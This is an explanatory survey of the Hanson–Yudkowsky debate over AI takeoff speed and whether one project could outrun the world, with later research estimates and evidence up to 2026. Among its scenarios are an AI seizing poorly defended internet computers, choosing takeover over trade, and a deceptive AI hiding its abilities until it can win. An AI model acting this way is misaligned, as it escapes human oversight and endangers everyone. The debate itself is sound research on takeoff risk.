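Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested, and his doubts about writing and farming were part of a wider test of it. In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", he took Yudkowsky to mean that new optimisation processes, such as natural selection or human culture, should cause the largest speed-ups, followed by changes to the protected level, such as sex or science, and then by ordinary inventions.

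Yudkowsky's account fit the record poorly. One list of major events in the fossil record has five entries, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Hanson thought that perhaps two of them had changed the protected level and that none was a new optimisation process. The more recent record was better evidence. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth by similar factors, but Yudkowsky's ranking seemed to imply that the arrival of humans should have raised it by far the most. Hanson also doubted that scientific thinking had caused the Industrial Revolution, because such thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that industry had needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

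Yudkowsky cared about how quickly new designs appear and spread, and had not meant to predict growth rates. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future change to the protected level would cause a speed-up if such changes had not caused the past ones. Yudkowsky could best reply that no earlier change removed the protected level altogether. But if nothing in the past resembles the event he predicted, the past can't confirm his prediction either.

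Hanson also argued that an AI might have complete access to its own design without having "anything like the wisdom" to improve it. EURISKO is an example.

### The growth equation

Yudkowsky represented recursion as a change in the equation for output. Without feedback, output depends on time, *y* = *f*(*t*), but with feedback, its rate of growth depends on the output so far, d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). He illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, to $30 after three years and $100 after ten, but if the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the interest compounds and the total grows exponentially.

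The disagreement is easier to see in a slightly more general equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*a*

*I* is the AI's ability and *c* sets the basic pace of improvement. The exponent *a* measures the returns on reinvested intelligence, meaning how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. When *a* is 1, ability grows by a constant percentage each year. When *a* is below 1, that percentage falls as the AI improves, and when *a* is above 1, it rises. The table starts with *I* = 1 and sets *c* at 0.1 a year.

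| Years | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. *I* has no natural unit, and physical limits would keep any real machine from reaching infinity. Yudkowsky did not think that solving such equations could describe a self-improving AI. Still, the three AIs in the table are within 15% of one another after five years, which shows how little early growth might reveal about later growth.

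Much of Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson is about the value of *a*. Hanson's 1998 example of an engineer who keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter gives *a* = 2 if redesign never gets harder, and *a* = 1 if each round is 1% harder than the last. Hanson expected the difficulty to rise, while Yudkowsky thought the evolution of the brain showed that the difficulty had not risen much.

The equation also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a process feeding on itself should either "flatline or blow up", and that a gentle takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Growth neither stops nor explodes for any *a* between 0 and 1, which is a wide range. His evidence from evolution does not clearly put *a* above 1. Steady pressure that produces steady progress is like the bond whose owner spends the interest, and adding feedback to that progress gives ordinary exponential growth,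 with *a* = 1. An explosion to infinity requires progress that was already accelerating before the feedback was added. Yudkowsky thought it probably had been, but only slightly, and he knew that others disputed this.

However, a fast takeoff does not require a high value of *a*. If *a* is 1, ability doubles about every seven years when *c* is 0.1 a year, and about every seven days when *c* is 0.1 a day. Several of Yudkowsky's other arguments concern *c*, or a sudden jump in *I*. Computer processors perform billions of steps a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. An AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements might finish much sooner by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, or by renting more computers. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a successful AI spreading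 to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

### *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment": how much additional intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thinking. He used the reactor analogy again to describe the possible results. If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, the world economy gradually speeds up, which he described as roughly Hanson's view. If *k* is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

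The speed of reinvestment matters as much as its size. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so it grew slowly. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, while one that can rewrite its own software might not have to wait at all.

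Yudkowsky then listed observations that a good theory should explain. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, which suggests diminishing returns. But better methods can make up for a lack of power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. The chipmaker Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but the power of its chips had grown even faster.

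Science fit Yudkowsky's argument less well. The number of papers published worldwide was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that social factors reduced the average scientist's contribution about as fast as the number of scientists grew. AIs might avoid this problem if he was right, but not if ideas were simply getting harder to find.

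He thought a single model should account for every case on this list, and that no one should choose a favourite, because each case is evidence about a different kind of investment. He proposed that each side first write down its theory as a set of growth curves and state which past observations would rule out which curves. Researchers could then put the rival theories into a common format, and finally test a broad range of curves against history. He hoped this would produce a few crude yes-or-no answers, and expected one of them to be "AI go FOOM? Yes!" The paper only proposes this work, so that answer still rested on his informal arguments.

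### Estimates from AI research

Other researchers have since tried to measure a narrower quantity, the returns to research on AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the possible outcomes as "foom" and "fizzle". Progress accelerates if a given percentage improvement in software leads to a larger percentage improvement in the next round, and slows down if it leads to a smaller one. The standard model, which comes from the economics of growth, is

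d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

where *A* is the quality of the software, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient then lets twice as many AI researchers run, so *R* rises in step with *A*. This gives the earlier growth equation, with *a* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *λ*/*β*, known as *r*, is greater than 1. For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and *a* is 1.2.

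In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which are based on past progress in three fields of AI research and fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AIs took over all the research, and nothing else held them back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the uncertainty is large. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, and that the data on research effort and results are poor.

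In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the research group Forethought put the chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, at about 60%. It estimated that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It thought that, averaged over a year, overall AI progress could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in methods. Even that would be much slower than the most extreme takeoffs Yudkowsky considered in 2013, when he allowed for a period of self-improvement lasting anywhere from seconds to years.

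These calculations treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that if this were true, enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2008, writing that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human.

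Tadepalli therefore measured two kinds of progress separately. Efficiency is how much research AIs can do with a given amount of computing power, on tasks they can do. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans slow the research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli estimated the return on capability at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Most of the doubt is about efficiency, because published estimates of how fast it has been improving differ by a factor of ten.

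An even chance is far below the confidence Yudkowsky expressed in 2013, but it is much too high to dismiss the idea on the grounds that past tools stopped improving one another.

### Limits on computing power and experiments

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that AIs use to think. AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a million brilliant AIs sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this objection with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used changes in the companies' mix of researchers and computers, as computing became cheaper relative to wages, to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is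 above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much thinking the AIs do.

Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Their second assumed that researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, so each experiment needs more computing power as models grow. It gave −0.10, a value that is impossible under the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and human researchers could set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu thought this implausible.

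The data cannot show which model is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on computing for research as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

Yudkowsky's general answer to bottlenecks was that an intelligent agent looks for ways around them. In 2013 he contrasted this with a pile of uranium, which does not push the control rod back out. AIs might design better experiments, or learn more from small experiments and existing data. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results for large ones, and that AIs might improve these predictions. They also warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale. How much they can learn depends partly on how the models behave, which greater intelligence might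 not change.

Some research also takes time no matter how many computers are available. Training a leading model can take three months or more. AIs could shorten this by finding more efficient training methods, or avoid it by repeatedly improving a model that has already finished its main training, but nobody knows how much either approach can achieve. Unless training becomes far faster, a takeoff lasting only days would have to happen without a new model being trained from scratch.

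## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

An AI that improved very quickly would not necessarily control the world. If many companies' AIs improved at about the same pace and used one another's discoveries, each would still face rivals nearly as strong. In this kind of takeoff, called global, the whole economy speeds up together. An AI with bad goals is then one danger among many, and other AIs, companies and governments might restrain it. In a local takeoff, one project pulls so far ahead that nobody else can stop it, so the goals of a single machine might settle everyone's future. Near the end of the 2008 debate, in "Wrapping Up", a chapter of his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

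The two men first argued about this on Overcoming Bias in June 2008, when Hanson published his outside view of the Singularity and Yudkowsky replied. The main debate ran from 12 November to mid-December, often with daily posts. Carl Shulman, who later worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and the American economist James Miller wrote guest posts. According to LessWrong, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

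### What makes a lead larger or smaller

Hanson began by asking what determines how far the best firm will beat the others when several compete to make an ordinary product, such as the next lawnmower or mobile phone. If the gap is likely to be large, each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. He listed fifteen factors that affect the gap, and Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added more. The table gives the main ones.

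| A leader gains more when | A leader gains less when |
|---|---|
| competitors start with very unequal resources | firms buy from one another, so suppliers share the winner's gains |
| winning once makes it easier to win again | information leaks and rivals copy the best product |
| seizing a resource costs much less than the resource is worth | shared standards make leaked information easier to use |
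| quality depends on a few crucial choices | quality depends on many small choices |
| competitors work for a long time before anyone compares the results | competitors own shares in one another |
| competitors have very different designs (Yudkowsky) | competitors can make binding agreements to share the proceeds (Yudkowsky) |
| a competitor's output quickly improves its own next round of work (Yudkowsky) | competitors have similar values (Hanson and Yudkowsky) |

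The pioneers of farming and industry gained much smaller leads than the first humans did, and Hanson thought this was because information leaked. A chimpanzee cannot copy a useful change in human genes, but people can copy one another's farms and factories. He asked what would stop AIs from copying one another in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs shared improvements with one another, people could not use them. A person cannot install a better algorithm in his own cortex or replace his neurons with faster ones. Humans would be like a country that nobody could invest in and that could not adopt new technology. This argument is a good reason to expect AIs as a group to outpace humans, but it does not show that one AI would outpace the others.

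### Content and architecture

Hanson expected AIs to copy one another because he thought intelligence consisted largely of accumulated knowledge. He called the small, separable parts of a system its "content" and its most important, least separable features its "architecture". Content includes facts and also habits, such as knowing which patterns deserve attention. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, a project that works alone has to gather all of its content itself, while its competitors can share theirs with one another.

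Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-built database of common sense. Hanson admired its size and thought anyone making a serious attempt at AI would want to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. He thought Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, while Cyc might only be able to count. He compared Cyc to a chimpanzee that has learned to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order. Hanson replied that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they spoke or heard were replaced with a random symbol.

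Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc was reasonable, but Hanson's argument does not depend on storing knowledge as sentences. Content that an AI learned from examples could be just as valuable and easy to copy.

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that good architecture came from a few deep insights. He expected a well-designed mind to need much less data than a person does, so a small team of programmers could teach it at first, and it could later learn from the large amount of material already on computers. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could trade what they learned. Even two copies of the same program that saw an apple for the first time might store the idea differently, and would have to build a common language before they could exchange thoughts about it. In 2008 a programmer could buy a database of chess games but not a ready-made understanding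 of chess. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI's improvements would mostly not spread to other AIs.

He also thought an economy was unlikely to contain many specialised AIs, each able to do one job as well as a person but no others. Humans use the whole mind to do a job such as biological research, so an AI that could do it as well could probably learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs.

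Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs, such as steam-powered cars, and then settle on common standards. He said the people Yudkowsky met at conferences on general AI were visionaries who each preferred their own approach, while commercial developers had customers to satisfy and tried much harder to make their products compatible. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

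He also tried to estimate how many insights a lone project would need. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's abilities would make it about a million times as capable, which he thought was far from enough. He guessed that an AI that began well below one person and ended up stronger than billions of people would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings.

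Yudkowsky did not accept this figure. He imagined programmers working for some years to bring an AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude, develop nanotechnology and use that to make the remaining improvement. Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, so the twenty insights in Hanson's example would be enough. But Yudkowsky's forecast then depends on the AI being able to use its intelligence to develop nanotechnology without much help from the outside world.

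### Doing without trade

Hanson had criticised this kind of assumption in a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, which he reprinted during the debate. Autarky means economic self-sufficiency. He thought people who write about the future tend to imagine space colonies, factories and intelligent machines that need almost nothing from anyone else, perhaps because human ancestors lived in small, independent tribes. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, yet few people want to build one there. Small groups can do more alone than they once could, but they can do still more by trading with the world. A local takeoff would require one field to advance without progress elsewhere, and its advances alone to be enough to take over the world.

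Yudkowsky agreed that most companies depend on others, but thought a project would become less dependent as it took control of more of its supply chain. In "Total Nano Domination" he imagined factories that could build almost anything from individual atoms, including solar cells and more factories. Even then, a country would not necessarily gain a sudden advantage. Factories might first make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, while rival countries made similar progress and kept their nuclear weapons. Designing useful products would also remain difficult after manufacturing became easy.

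The race would become less stable if researchers were emulated brains (ems) running on computers that those factories had built. Suppose they think 10,000 times as fast as people, and one country finds a way to speed them up by 50%, fifty minutes before its rivals do. Fifty minutes would be nearly a year to these researchers, which might be long enough to find several more improvements. The same discovery in 2008 would have been no more than technology news, because using it would have meant building a new chip factory. Yudkowsky used this scenario, which he did not expect to happen, to argue that leads which hardly matter today could become decisive once research and manufacturing were both very fast.

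He also thought an AI with a large lead would have little reason to share it. If trading were worth 10 to an AI and taking over the universe were worth 1,000, it would choose to take over. These illustrative numbers leave out the chance that the attempt would fail, which depends on the size of the lead.

### Emulations and a sudden lead

Hanson expected brain emulations (ems) to arrive before AI designed from scratch, and in "Emulations Go Foom" he described how he thought competition to build them would work. Once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail, but the first success would attract enormous investment, and he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its ems cheaper than human workers, mostly through many small improvements. Huge potential revenue would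 tempt someone to sell or rent ems, even if this gave away secrets. The winners might become far richer than Bill Gates, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but neither would have absolute power.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that might follow the invention of "ems", which are human brains emulated on computers. Most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They live in a few crowded cities and earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on.

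Shulman thought that a group with cheap ems would not need to sell them and could instead put them to work making better ems. Expert staff would be scarce before the group had cheap ems, but afterwards it could make as many copies of its best engineer as its computers could run. A government could take over the project and give it much of the country's computing power, and millions of copies could start work immediately. He expected any American or Chinese president who understood the technology to do this.

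Shulman set out the effect in a simple model:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the research already done on emulation, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers one unit of hardware can run. More research makes the software more efficient, so the same hardware runs more researchers, who do more research. Shulman argued that growth would be steady only if *e* depended on *s* in exactly the right way, and that ten times the hardware would then cause an explosion. The second claim does not follow, because if *e* is proportional to *s*, research grows exponentially with any amount of hardware, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. That would still be a very large advantage over a rival with fewer computers.

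Hanson accused Shulman of "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a company that uses its ems for research gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so using them costs far more than making them. He added that being good at making ems does not make a company good at finding ways to improve them. Shulman answered that the leader alone would know how to make affordable ems, so it would get a far higher return on its research spending than anyone else. Selling the ems early would risk losing that secret. Miller objected that a rival could raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to be profitable in the long run. Shulman replied that this would work only if lenders trusted the law to enforce repayment and the company could approach them without its government seizing the technology.

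Hanson's reasoning is sound for an established market with several sellers. Shulman's argument was about the period before such a market exists, which might seem short to people but very long to ems. In a month of secrecy, an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of more than eighty years to work.

They also disagreed about whether a large population of ems would cooperate. Shulman imagined a government choosing loyal people to copy, testing the copies thoroughly and regularly restoring them from old backups to keep their values from changing. Hanson replied that twins fight and political movements split. Shulman argued that this was a problem for Hanson's own forecast. He described millions of copies of a programmer called Alice who know an obsolete computer language. A newer set of copies, the Bobs, will do the work for less, so the Alices can no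 longer pay for their computers, and the humans who own the computers plan to switch them off. If the Alices resist, the owners may lose everything. But if the owners can make millions of ems accept death quietly, they can probably also make an army of ems obey them, and one group could use that army to take over the world.

Hanson later wrote that people would authorise new copies only if they expected them to have lives worth living. He relied on shared laws to restrain ems, as he did with robots. But an em that agreed to its contract when it was first copied might change its mind when it was due to be switched off. Shulman's dilemma remains a serious objection to the peaceful version of Hanson's forecast.

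Miller doubted that a slow start would reduce the danger. The first em might need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and think at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then know that cheaper ems were coming, and governments might spend trillions of dollars to get them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly, yet each would gain by taking more risks than the other.

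### Total tech wars

This kind of reasoning worried Hanson. In "Total Tech Wars" he argued that people can describe any new technology as a contest and any contest as a total war, in which each side must devote everything to victory and never cooperate with the other. If one powerful group believes this, its rivals have to behave as if it were true, which makes total war "a self-fulfilling prophecy." Writers who discuss future technology carelessly could therefore help start the conflict they fear. Hanson added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the benefits of being first. He wanted em companies to seek profits and depend on one another, because they expected other companies to do the same.

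Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total tech war", which he thought more inflammatory than anything he had written. He distinguished three possibilities:

- Technology might advance smoothly enough that nobody could take over, whether or not the competitors shared their work.
- A leader might be able to take over only if the competitors stopped sharing.
- Some discoveries might be so powerful, or so difficult to share, that one competitor could take over however much they had cooperated before.

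Fear of a race could cause one only in the second case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably fell into the second case and AI into the third.

Hanson was right that expectations can cause a race, and Yudkowsky was right that this does not show how powerful the next discovery will be. Hanson also argued that people who announce they are building an AI that will take over the world will look like enemies to everyone who believes them, however kind they say the AI will be. This applied to Yudkowsky himself, who replied that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone.

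### Singletons and decisive advantages

Yudkowsky defined a winner-takes-all technology as one that tends to give a single group the option of becoming a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-making power at the top. The group might not use that option, and a singleton need not be tyrannical. It could be a federal world government with its own army, or a set of basic rules that people could change by an 80% vote.

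Yudkowsky was more afraid of a future without any such power. He borrowed Hanson's idea of a race to "burn the cosmic commons", in which competing colonists use up the resources of space because anyone who holds back loses them to somebody else. He also thought only a global authority could prevent slavery or torture inside privately owned computers. Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose what kind they got, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require.

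Bostrom's *Superintelligence* connected this argument with the speed of takeoff. Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. If takeoff lasted only days or weeks, he thought two projects were unlikely to go through it at the same time, so the leader would probably gain such an advantage. If it lasted years, several projects could go through it at once. Whether one project could outrun the rest therefore depends partly on growth rates, which Hanson and Yudkowsky already disagreed about.

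Bostrom's book did not change Hanson's mind. Hanson responded to it in a 2014 blog post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a late addition to his exchange with Yudkowsky.

### Why they could not agree

Hanson and Yudkowsky both believed that rational people should not agree to disagree. They had in mind the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start with the same assumptions, reason perfectly and know each other's opinions must have the same opinions.

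Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with a coin. Suppose Ann has evidence that favours heads by 4 to 1, so she tells Ben that the chance of heads is 80%. Ben combines her evidence with his own and answers 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. His own evidence must therefore favour tails by 12 to 1, and Ann should accept his answer. But if Ben thinks Ann overrates her evidence, he may count it as only 2 to 1, which means his own favours tails by only 6 to 1. If Ann is sure that hers is worth 4 to 1, she should put the chance of heads at 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which does not follow from its own numbers.) Their disagreement is now about how far Ann can trust her own judgement rather than about the coin.

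Yudkowsky thought real disputes get stuck here, because nobody can see how another person reaches a conclusion. He warned that people who refuse to change their minds usually say that the other side has clearly wrong arguments, has not understood theirs, or is biased, and creationists make all three claims about scientists.

In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky tried to explain why he and Hanson disagreed. He thought Hanson, as an economist, pictured future minds as sealed boxes that behaved like people but cost less to make. Yudkowsky had spent his career trying to understand what was inside, and he argued that a mind with a bigger brain, a better design or a million times the speed would not behave like a larger number of people. He also suspected Hanson of a double standard, because Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's concepts were untested, yet Hanson's own paper on economic growth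 with machine intelligence applied economic models to a world nobody had seen.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky trusted his own concepts too much and found his own story too exciting. As Hanson told it, a few geniuses understand the mind, create a god and decide the fate of the universe, while almost everything earlier generations learned becomes unnecessary. Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views "even poorly". In "What Core Argument?" Hanson complained that very few AI researchers or economists expected growth anywhere near as fast as Yudkowsky did, and that vivid descriptions of how much better minds could be did not show that anyone would soon find the improvements.

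In reply, Yudkowsky listed his conclusions without trying to justify them. He wrote that his argument would still work if takeoff lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for that long.

Each diagnosis was partly right. Economic models of ordinary workers could not show what a redesigned mind would do, and Yudkowsky had no independent test of his own account. He and Hanson briefly discussed asking Hanson's colleague Garett Jones, an economist who studied intelligence and growth, to judge between their models, but Jones had already read Hanson's paper and liked it.

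Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about what people should do. In the last days of the debate, Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky's work on making a takeoff safe, even though he thought a local takeoff was unlikely. His only objection was that if enough people overestimated the chances of a local takeoff, they would give too little attention to other important futures.

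## What AI systems built since 2012 show about the disagreement

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about machines that nobody had built. Neural networks began to overtake other AI methods in 2012, and by late 2026 they could do software jobs that take a skilled person a day and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. These systems show how machines gained their abilities, how fast those abilities grew, how many companies share the lead and whether the machines do what their makers want. They can't show how a takeoff ends, because none of them is a superintelligence.

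### Learning from human writing

None of the main forecasts about the route to machine intelligence came true. Hanson expected engineers to copy human brains. Douglas Lenat spent decades having people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky expected a small team with deep insights to design a compact "seed" program that would rewrite itself. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learned mainly by predicting text, most of it written by people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness the results of this one simple process, though it may look like many techniques for many abilities.

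Yudkowsky claimed support from this trend early. In October 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its design was simpler than that of earlier versions, and it surpassed human players after three days on four of Google's specialised chips. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that the program played better without centuries of human Go strategy, although Hanson had treated accumulated knowledge as a barrier to sudden progress. One laboratory had managed this without a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them, without the kind of self-improvement he had emphasised in 2008. He concluded that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

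Hanson replied that he had never denied AI could advance quickly at a single task. Computers had long been better than people at sorting lists and fitting statistical trends, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool of this kind. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Hanson thought this would take complicated combinations of many tools, as most useful software does. He estimated that at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away.

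Go was an easy case for Yudkowsky, because the rules are simple, both players see the whole board and a computer can play itself millions of times. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view proposed a better test: whether AI systems would keep gaining abilities for years without becoming more complicated. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) largely passed it. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that they combined a simple, off-the-shelf design with enormous computing power and still beat many specialised programs. Hanson's 2008 claim that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture looks much less plausible now.

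Yudkowsky had also wrongly expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does, and its designers to understand why it worked. In September 2021 he acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. The networks needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which fits Hanson's idea that intelligence consists largely of accumulated content, though he had not expected a machine to absorb so much of it at once.

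Small improvements mattered too. In a comment on an earlier Overcoming Bias post by Hanson about Go, a reader described how a program had come to beat the best human players of Arimaa, another board game. The program had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, and most added much less.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Paul Christiano took over the case for a gradual takeoff with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and he and Yudkowsky debated it at length in late 2021. Christiano's case did not rely on emulations, and he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which would be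 obvious. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a useful invention nearly always comes first, so people would have an AI that was mediocre at improving itself before anyone built one that was great at it.

Yudkowsky answered that progress can be smooth on a measure that researchers identify afterwards and still have abrupt effects. No weaker atomic bomb preceded the first one, and the Wright brothers did not succeed by giving a failed aeroplane bigger wings. He also doubted that economic statistics would give any warning, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it could win. With such regulation, AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

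When they returned to apes, Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. He said AI companies, by contrast, look for every change that makes their products more useful, which leaves fewer large gains to find by chance. Yudkowsky agreed that this should alter the path of progress, but he saw no reason to conclude that weaker general AIs would have proportionately weaker effects.

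Both men looked for evidence in the news. Yudkowsky counted one result in October 2021 as slightly favouring Christiano. In November he thought that EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games unusually quickly, falsified Christiano's view of current AI. He also recalled that expert forecasters had given the original AlphaGo only a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader found that two forecasting sites had put AlphaGo's chance at about 65%, which makes the victory much less surprising.

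One disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky could be tested clearly. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and recorded that Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, because he had also thought it unlikely.

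### How fast progress has been

Neither of Christiano's doublings has happened. World output grew by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, and at that rate it would take more than twenty years to double. AI systems have improved much faster.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, whom METR times on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He noted that there had been no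 very large jumps in progress, even though companies had greatly increased the scale of training.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months per doubling.

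The change surprised even people who follow the subject closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66). Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure is close to the original guess, although the new tasks make the comparison rough.

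These numbers are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The speed of improvement is more reliable, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

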